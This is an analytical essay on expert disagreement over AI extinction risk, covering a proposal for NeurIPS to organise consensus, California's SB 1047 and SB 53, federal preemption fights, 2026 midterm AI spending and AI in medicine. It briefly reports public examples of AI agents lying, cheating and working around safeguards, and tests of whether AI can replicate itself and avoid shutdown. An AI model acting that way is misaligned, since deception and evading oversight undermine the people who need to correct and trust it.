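Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares see the disagreement among AI experts as a sign of an immature field. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. They say immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near understanding it well enough to build an atomic bomb. AI developers, however, can train more and more capable systems without understanding how they work.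 Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing ever larger bombs while two thirds of the leading physicists warn of the radiation and the other third scoff. They accept that disagreement alone doesn't prove their thesis.

There is good evidence that AI research is an immature field. AI Impacts compares AI with two older scares in physics. During the Second World War, scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they had enough theory to calculate that it almost certainly wouldn't. In 1999 physicists considered whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. They reasoned that cosmic rays had long been producing similar collisions on the Moon without destroying it. AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate the risk of extinction and no comparable evidence from nature.

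Yudkowsky and Soares's own comparison is less fair. They suggest that nearly every scientist on the bomb project would have said global thermonuclear war posed a substantial risk of global catastrophe. But that is about how bad such a war would be, while AI experts mostly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Physicists might have disagreed just as much about how likely a nuclear war was.

The field's immaturity is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of doom. AI Impacts reports Yudkowsky's view that a powerful AI built with current techniques would be "roughly certain to kill everybody". If nobody understands these systems well enough to call them safe, one can ask how anyone can be nearly certain that they would be fatal. He could reply that a person who builds a rocket without understanding rockets can expect it to crash, even without knowing which part will fail. That reply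 assumes that only a few of the possible outcomes are successes, which the sceptics dispute.

The rival explanation is that experts haven't agreed on the danger because there is too little evidence for it. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of extinction risk estimates. This explanation is somewhat plausible, since scientists usually reach agreement as evidence accumulates, and a claim that never gains support after years of work is probably wrong. But if the fear were simply baseless, we might expect experts to agree on that, as they do about GM food, and AI researchers haven't agreed that the risk is negligible.

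The two readings can both be true. In 1974 genetic engineering was an immature field, its experts disagreed, and the worst fears turned out to be unfounded. In climate science, by contrast, an early speculative argument turned out to be broadly right. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence notes that in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the Earth, about eighty years before anything like a consensus formed.

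So early disagreement preceded a mostly false alarm in one case and a real problem in the other. If disagreement is about equally common before false alarms and real problems, it should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. Two examples can't establish how common it is, but they do show that neither camp can treat the lack of consensus as an argument in its favour.

How quickly evidence arrives matters more. Biologists could test their fears within a few years, using weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories. Some evidence about AI has arrived quickly too. The post on Planned Obsolescence points to thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. These examples and the Hugging Face breach give some support to the fear of losing control, but they don't establish that AI would cause extinction, or how likely that is.

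Researchers may also struggle to keep up. The post describes a randomised trial in which METR found that early 2025 AI tools seemed to slow programmers down slightly. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI. The author takes the dangers seriously but sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for scientific evidence, fearing that looser standards are more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good rules for AI. The author still thinks the usual scientific caution could be fatal here, and hopes that AI will produce evidence fast enough for a consensus to form in time.

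### The NeurIPS proposal

Scientists can also organise consensus. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (October 2025), the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on this job. Bommasani argues that many people produce evidence about AI and a few summarise it, but nobody has a proper process for turning it into agreement. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led with 96 experts, mainly summarises evidence, and the international AI summits are too entangled with politics. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024, and AI researchers respect it.

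His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. It aims to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors with a balance of disciplines, regions and institutions. The authors reach conclusions through repeated discussion instead of votes. Where they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to ranges of probability, and they may describe rival interpretations. Governments then go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

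Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start small, with a year-round working group, a track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and conference debates with surveys of researchers before and after. The surveys would be useful even if the rest of the plan failed, since they could measure whether the debates changed anyone's mind.

The main objection is that AI researchers are too divided. Some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others expect it to be an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC's long effort. He adds that opponents can often agree on narrower matters, such as better ways to measure risk, or on how to reduce an uncertainty they can't yet resolve.

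The second part of this reply is stronger than the first. When the IPCC began, climate scientists had nearly a century of theory behind them and were all studying the same planet. The IPCC has produced six reports in 37 years. AI researchers would have to agree about systems that change within months, and companies don't have to show their most capable systems to the conference, so persistent effort might not be enough.

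Bommasani acknowledges that seeking consensus also has a drawback. Critics of the IPCC argue that it concentrates on expected outcomes, where scientists can agree on numbers, and may play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme outcomes, which matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to slow down. If a NeurIPS report omitted them for lack of agreement, policymakers could think they were unlikely. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks it could manage this as it already does conflicts of interest in peer review, but a statement on regulation would affect its sponsors far more than a decision about one paper.

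Some researchers would object that a scientific conference should not deal with policy at all. Partly for that reason, his two example topics are technical: which tests of AI models are trustworthy, and how a law should decide which models it covers. Under President Biden, the US government used a threshold of $10^{26}$ computing operations in training, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good enough proxy for danger. He deliberately leaves out broader questions, such as whether to regulate AI now.

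Even complete success would therefore leave researchers free to disagree about how fast AI should go, but it would help with several of the proposals for restraint. Checkpoints on AI development and Amodei's plan to let the government block dangerous models would both work only if people trusted the tests. The most informative question in the Forecasting Research Institute's project was whether evaluators would conclude that AI can replicate itself and avoid being shut down. If researchers agreed beforehand on what would count as evidence for that, both sceptics and worried researchers would find it harder to dismiss a result that went against their views.

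## What the divide has done to AI legislation in the United States

Lawmakers have acted while AI researchers still disagree. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI while prominent researchers campaigned for and against it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, supported the bill, and LeCun opposed it.

### California's SB 1047

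Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047 in February 2024. He wanted to prevent disasters such as mass deaths from a weapon of mass destruction, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did more than 500 million dollars of damage. The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and more than 100 million dollars to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification cost more than 10 million dollars. Developers could train models above the threshold but took on duties if they did, whereas the treaty that Scher and colleagues later proposed would forbid developers from crossing its threshold.

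Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) sets out those duties. Developers would have to write a safety plan, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, but they could work out the details themselves. They would have to be able to shut down every copy of the model that they controlled. An outside auditor would check their compliance every year. The state's attorney general could sue a company once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and employees who reported dangers would gain legal protection.

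*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called California's SB 1047 "the bare minimum". The professors pointed out that no company would need a government agency's permission to train or release a model, and that sandwich shops faced more regulation than potentially catastrophic AI systems. They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That doesn't follow, because a company has to pay its auditors and lawyers even if no disaster happens.

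The opponents included Andrew Ng, Ion Stoica of Berkeley and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Li argued that the shutdown rule would kill open models, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out, and said that safety researchers depend on such models. House Science Committee Democrats objected that the standards and tests the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped, and cited disagreement among safety researchers themselves. This was a good objection to the audits, which can only be as informative as the available tests, but a weaker one to requiring a company to have a safety plan.

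Bengio replied to Li in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), calling the bill a light-touch first step. In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, some academics who disagreed about the risks agreed that the governor should sign it. The companies were divided too. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that Hinton, Jan Leike (a former OpenAI safety researcher) and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI signed a letter in favour, while OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with the view that all such laws are regulatory capture.

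### How the objections changed the bill

The Brookings commentary, which is broadly sympathetic to the bill, separates sound objections from false ones. One sound objection was that an early version let a developer alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. The shutdown rule was also ambiguous about open models until Wiener limited it to models under the developer's control.

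Other objections misdescribed the text. Critics said that developers would have to prove their models safe, although the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", which courts have applied for centuries and which is probably less strict. The startup investor Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The criminal penalty was for perjury, which requires a deliberate lie, but Wiener removed it.

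Anthropic requested the change that weakened the bill most. Earlier versions let the attorney general sue a company for negligent safety practices before anyone was hurt. Wiener limited such suits to cases where a catastrophe was imminent or had already occurred. After the amendments, Amodei judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he remained unsure.

### Polls about different versions of one bill

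Both sides claimed public support. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours caution, polled Californians and found support for SB 1047 (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) found the opposite in August. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, then wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, for AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

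| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and jobs leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a new board and lawsuits, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

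Rosenblatt's respondents were judging a different law, one that fined small startups and had no stated benefits. The real bill exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training. The results therefore don't show that voters changed their minds twice in two months. According to The American Prospect, the California Chamber of Commerce defended Rosenblatt's question by saying it came from the bill's language on penalties. The September question deserves the most trust because an opponent of the bill helped write it.

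Party cues may also have affected answers in that poll. On the plain question, 68 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans supported the bill. Another question named prominent people and groups on each side, with Musk, Hinton and a trade union in favour and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, among the critics. This time 50 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans sided with the supporters, so the gap shrank from 15 points to three. Colson and Ball did not assign the questions at random, and the second one also summarised each side's arguments, so the names may not fully explain the change.

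### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports his main reason, that a law covering only large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Michigan Public (2024) reports that he also worried about burdening California's leading AI companies while they competed in a global race.

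These reasons support different kinds of law. If small models are just as dangerous as large ones, the law should be broader, but a broader law would have covered the startups that opponents wanted to protect. Concern for the companies supports a lighter law, which is what Newsom signed a year later.

### The working group

Newsom asked three people to lead a group of experts: Li, who had just campaigned against the bill; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Rishi Bommasani, who later proposed that NeurIPS organise scientific consensus, was one of the two lead writers. The draft's reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill, Stoica, who had opposed it, and Arvind Narayanan.

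The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in June 2025. It neither endorses nor opposes any particular bill. It accepts that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, and focuses on measures that would produce better evidence. Under these measures, companies would publish more about their data, safety practices and tests. Outside researchers could examine models without fear of being sued, employees could report dangers, and a government agency would collect reports of harm, much as agencies already do for cyberattacks.

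People who expect a catastrophe and people who consider the idea speculative can both support such measures, since both expect the evidence to prove them right. The report also makes concessions to both camps. Sceptics often stress marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what search engines and other existing tools allow, and the report advises lawmakers to consider it. But it rejects the idea that lawmakers must wait for harm to occur, arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do enormous damage.

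Bommasani and colleagues thought the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The companies had produced much of this evidence themselves, which made it harder for opponents of regulation to dismiss it as the work of outside alarmists.

### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

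Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53. He rewrote it in July 2025 to include the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first law on frontier AI safety. The table compares the final version of SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

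| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over $10^{26}$ operations and 100 million dollars to train | Over $10^{26}$ operations; the heaviest duties fall only on companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish an edited version | Write, follow and publish |
| Duty to prevent catastrophe | Reasonable care | No general duty of this kind |
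| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in imminent danger |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits over actual or imminent catastrophes | Fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation, including for ignoring one's own plan |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
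| Public computing cluster | Created | A consortium to design one |

SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047 in most respects, but not all. Under SB 53, California can fine a company that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, even if nothing goes wrong. The amended SB 1047, as Brookings describes it, would have made the attorney general wait until a catastrophe was at least imminent.

The governor signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, although the two bills had almost the same support in the Senate. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8. The governor's stated objection to SB 1047 doesn't explain the different decisions, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and then limits its main duties to rich companies. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against relying on the usual measures of a company's size, since small firms can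 build influential models, as DeepSeek did.

The lighter duties are the most likely explanation. The law left out audits, a shutdown rule and a new duty of care, so companies had much less to object to, and many had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The working group probably helped too, since Newsom had chosen its leaders and could present the law as the result of their advice. By then he also had a stronger argument for state action. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he pointed to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". These changes happened at the same time, so nobody can say how much each mattered.

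In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers, on the condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law.

### The federal attempt to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as a clause in a large budget bill. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Despite that margin, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again by November.

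President Trump then acted without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department team solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency has the power to override state AI laws. By the end of November 2026 Congress had still not passed a law that settled the question.

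The case for one national rulebook rests mainly on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its president, Matt Schruers, says conflicting requirements weigh most on small businesses, such as online safety laws that demand age checks while limiting the personal data a company may use for them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This worry is reasonable even without the association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

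In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI framework that would block certain state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. California's SB 53 deals with two of these.

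After the midterm elections, Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor. Suppose a federal law required companies to report incidents within 30 days, while California required 15 and another state allowed 60. A ceiling would apply the 30-day limit everywhere, while a floor would let California keep its 15 days and require only the laxer state to change. A floor preserves stricter state laws, but it leaves companies with many of the differences they want to remove. Obernolte had not agreed to it by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

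### Why the coalitions crossed party lines

The dispute over preemption is about both how strictly government should regulate AI and which government should do it. Many Republicans who dislike regulation also dislike Washington overriding the states. Some want both strict rules and state control. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, that resembled SB 53 and added a duty to protect children who use chatbots. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed there. In June 2026 Fiefia unseated a Republican senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He was also one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

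Governors have an obvious interest in keeping their powers. In November, governors of both parties asked Congress to let states keep regulating uses of AI in areas they already oversee, while the federal government handled national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

Democrats have also been divided. Pelosi and other Democratic members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and a Democratic governor vetoed it. Many of these opponents represented California, whose economy depends on AI companies. Lawmakers' positions have therefore followed the level of government they serve in and the industries they represent, as well as their party. That may change in 2027, because the Trump administration is now pushing hardest for preemption and Democrats will control both houses of Congress.

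### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two rival networks of political committees tried to influence who would write these laws. Both relied on super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The donation figures below come from federal filings reported in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

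| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of differing state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

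These sums were spent by groups that want to shape AI policy. They don't include what campaigns spent on advertisements made with AI, or the same donors' other political spending. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Most of Leading the Future's riskier candidates lost. For example, its network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump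 had carried by 18 points.

Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. Because the side that spent almost twice as much lost, the result is weak evidence that money decided the race. The victory also set the group back, because OpenAI employees protested and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million.

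Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law. Democrats did well generally this year, so Public First's money may not have been decisive either. Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

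### What happened to lawmaking

The clearest effect of the fighting over AI is delay. California's law came a year later than it might have, and Congress had passed no comparable law 17 months after the Senate's vote. In California, large majorities passed both bills, and the delay came from a governor under industry pressure rather than from party polarisation. Disagreement among experts contributed, because House Science Committee Democrats could cite it as a reason to hold back. In Washington, ordinary procedure explains much of the delay. A bill must pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders also oppose a special panel on AI because it would intrude on their jurisdiction. Partisan sorting could worsen the delay if Trahan's bill loses its Republican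 co-author.

The bills also became narrower, apparently because of lobbying. Brookings attributes the limit on the attorney general's powers to Anthropic, and the loss of the criminal penalty to a campaign by investors. In Utah the pressure came from the White House. While xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on giving people notice. In each case a particular company or official wanted a specific change, and these changes would probably have happened in a less divided country too.

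Lawmakers shifted from restraint to transparency for more than one reason. None of these state bills limited how fast AI could be developed, but SB 1047 came closest to restraint, since its duty of care could have made a company hold back a dangerous model. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* attributes the struggles of broader state laws to heavy resistance from business and discouragement from the federal government. But the working group had recommended transparency on its merits, so the shift was also a compromise between experts who disagreed about the danger.

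It may not last. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill creating a framework for independent audits of AI, a year after SB 53 left audits out. In *The Merits of SB 813*, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues had joined Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, in supporting the idea. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add audits for companies that use AI to build better AI, the feedback loop that Amodei's proposed law focuses on.

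Both sides cited experts who supported their position. By September 2024 a pollster could list Hinton and Bengio as if they were endorsing a candidate. Lobbyists have long chosen experts who agree with them, and this works whenever experts disagree. Polarisation would be to blame if belonging to a camp changed experts' own views of a provision. Li's claim that the bill would harm "budding coders", whom it exempted, may be an example, but she could also have meant that they would lose access to open models. Researchers could test this by showing experts the same clause and varying which camp is said to have proposed it. The setting also seems to matter, since several people who had campaigned against one another in 2024 contributed to the same working group report within a year.

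Distrust of motives is the closest thing here to affective polarisation, and the evidence for it is mostly quotations from people involved in the dispute. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, the head of a group critical of technology companies accuses the super PAC of trying to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety. Bores blamed his defeat on AI "oligarchs". One obvious source of this suspicion is that rival AI companies and their investors were funding both sides. Nobody has measured whether the distrust makes lawmakers less willing to listen to one another. Some lawmakers are still cooperating. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members.

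Open conflict arguably improved the laws in ways that a quick, quiet agreement might not have. Critics found the flaw in SB 1047's liability rules and forced Wiener to clarify what he meant by a shutdown. The bill at first defined the models it covered by computing power alone, but a cost threshold added later protects small companies as computing gets cheaper. The veto led to the working group, whose report gave SB 53 a better basis than SB 1047 had.

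But some of the changes answered false claims, and the most important one simply weakened the bill. California also had no frontier safety law for 15 months after the veto, while the companies were reporting growing dangers. Whether the slower route was justified depends largely on whether SB 53's incident reports reveal failures that companies would otherwise have hidden. If they do, California gained a useful law that a governor would sign. Dropping the audits was a mistake if companies report little and an auditor later finds serious problems.

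## Health technology

California's law on frontier AI relies on companies to report their own safety incidents. Medicine has had stricter rules for decades. A manufacturer usually has to show that a new drug or high-risk device is safe and works before selling it, and has to report injuries afterwards. Health regulators are therefore used to weighing the deaths caused by delaying a good treatment against those caused by approving a bad one too soon, a choice that is new to AI developers.

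### Weighing delay against harm

Suppose a company offers hospitals an AI tool that warns doctors about strokes. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the tool works, it saves 10 lives a month. There is a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case it causes 30 deaths a month by reassuring doctors about patients who need urgent treatment. A 12-month trial would show whether the tool has the flaw. Hospitals can wait for the trial, or start now and stop if somebody notices a flaw.

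If the tool works, waiting costs 120 lives. Compared with waiting, starting now therefore saves on average

$$0.8 \times 120 - 0.2 \times 30 \times D = 96 - 6D$$

lives, where $D$ is the number of months before hospitals notice a flaw and stop. ($D$ can exceed 12, because a trial is hard to run once every hospital already uses the tool.) If they notice within three months, starting now saves 78 lives. If they take two years, it costs 48. The break-even point is 16 months.

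The answer depends mainly on how quickly hospitals would notice a flaw. With a three-month $D$, starting now is better if the chance of a flaw is no more than 57 per cent. With a two-year $D$, that limit falls to about 14 per cent. Two doctors could agree on everything else about the tool but disagree about releasing it because they differ on how quickly hospitals would catch mistakes.

Hospitals have sometimes been slow to notice flaws in the technology they use. They were already using the sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise when outside researchers found how poorly it worked. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip, can give readings that are too high in people with darker skin, so some patients don't get the oxygen they need. Doctors used them for decades before this problem became widely known.

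The example also shows a limit of using medicine as a guide to the wider dispute. A hospital can switch off a faulty tool, so the harm ends after $D$ months, but people who fear losing control of superintelligence think nobody could switch it off.

### The doctors' call for a moratorium

In May 2023, seven weeks after the pause letter, some doctors and public health experts applied the fear behind it to medicine in a *BMJ Global Health* article. The lead authors were David McCoy of the United Nations University and Frederik Federspiel of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, according to The Star's *Health experts ‘must raise alarm on AI threats’*. Other authors belonged to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) reports that the group compared AI to the nuclear weapons of the 1980s.

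BMJ Group's press release *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* gives the doctors' and experts' reasons. AI can analyse huge amounts of personal data, which helps governments watch people and helps campaigners manipulate voters. It can guide cheap weapons that choose their own human targets. It may also eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade, and unemployment is bad for health. Machines much more intelligent than people might also harm or subjugate them, deliberately or not.

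Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ* reports a demand for a moratorium on "self-improving artificial general intelligence", which would not affect a tool for reading mammograms. The press release overstates this demand as a moratorium on AI research until governments regulate the technology.

That makes the proposal much easier to defend against the charge that it would lead to patients' deaths. But a moratorium on self-improving AI would address only the last of the four dangers that motivate it, because surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses don't require a machine that improves itself. The article's other requests, such as international cooperation and stronger public institutions, would have to deal with the rest.

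Some of the medical evidence was also weaker than it looked. Common Dreams quotes the article's example of an "AI-driven pulse oximeter" that overestimated oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. Pulse oximeters do have this flaw, but the best-known evidence for it comes from ordinary ones, which don't use AI. The example supports testing devices on a wide range of patients, whether or not the devices use AI.

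Few replies dealt with the moratorium directly. A month later, *Artificial intelligence for global health* (Pujari, Reis and colleagues, 2023), an editorial by World Health Organization (WHO) staff, urged "cautious optimism with safeguards". It shared the worries about bias, misleading answers and privacy, but it was about chatbots in health care, not superintelligence. *Global health in the age of AI* (Faerron Guzmán, 2024) accepted that AI poses existential risks but recommended nearly the opposite of a moratorium, that people who work in global health help develop AI so that it serves vulnerable populations.

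In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues object to existential-risk talk in general. They argue that it diverts attention from current harms, and that technology companies have a conflict of interest when they lead debates on ethics. They also complain that people rarely compare the risk from AI with other threats to humanity, such as drug-resistant microbes, or take into account the existential dangers AI might help prevent. They still want people to take the risk seriously alongside these other concerns.

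Their criticism doesn't fit the doctors' article very well, because the doctors weren't selling AI and most of their reasons concerned harms that had begun or were close. The critics' point about comparison is better, since a doctor who wants to stop self-improving AI because it might kill everyone should also ask whether that AI would help stop the next pandemic.

The call seems to have gained little support in medicine. Two years later, Armitage (2025) wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* that medical journals had published very little on the subject. He thinks AGI could cause human extinction. He proposes a coalition of health professionals modelled on the doctors' movement against nuclear war, but doesn't ask for a moratorium.

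### The promise of faster cures

Andreessen's argument that slowing AI costs lives applies most directly to medicine. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had already pointed to AI's medical benefits in May 2023, when he responded to the pause letter, which he hadn't signed. Sam Altman went further in January 2025, promising at the White House launch of a $500 billion plan for AI data centres that "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate" (Shaywitz, 2025, *The Future of AI and Health, Part I*). Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, said at the same event that AI could help design a cancer vaccine for an individual patient in about 48 hours.

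Shaywitz contrasts these promises with the doubts of people who develop or study drugs. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who later became a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pointed out that much published research is fraudulent or can't be repeated, and that a model trained on it can't discover what no experiment has yet detected. Derek Lowe, a veteran drug chemist, argued that AI speeds up the earliest and cheapest part of the work. Most candidate drugs fail later, in human trials, often because researchers chose the wrong biological target.

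If a hypothetical drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve, a tool that halves discovery time would bring it to patients in 10 years instead of 12. Even instant discovery would leave eight years of testing and approval. AI would help far more if it could predict which drugs will fail, because researchers could then skip those trials. Lowe agrees that this would be a revolution, but saw no such tools in early 2025.

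AI has become much better at research since then, so Shaywitz's judgement of the tools may already be out of date. The bottleneck he describes would still exist, because AI can't shorten a five-year follow-up of patients. It could find earlier signs of whether a treatment works, which is close to what Amodei wants regulators to prepare for. Shaywitz is cautiously optimistic about using AI to design trials and manage their paperwork.

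This weakens but doesn't remove the medical case against slowing frontier development. Many of the benefits Armitage lists, such as finding breast cancer or diabetic eye disease in medical images, come from specialised systems that no proposal for pacing would affect. A six-month delay to the strongest general models would matter most if those models were about to shorten trials or find cures that specialised tools can't. If slow trials and approvals are what hold cures back, speeding those up would be a better way to save lives.

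### The forecast about radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

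The longer deadline passed in November 2026, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. American programmes offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record. The Mayo Clinic had 55 per cent more radiologists that year than in 2016, although it uses AI widely. AI has also spread through the specialty. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and about three quarters are for radiology.

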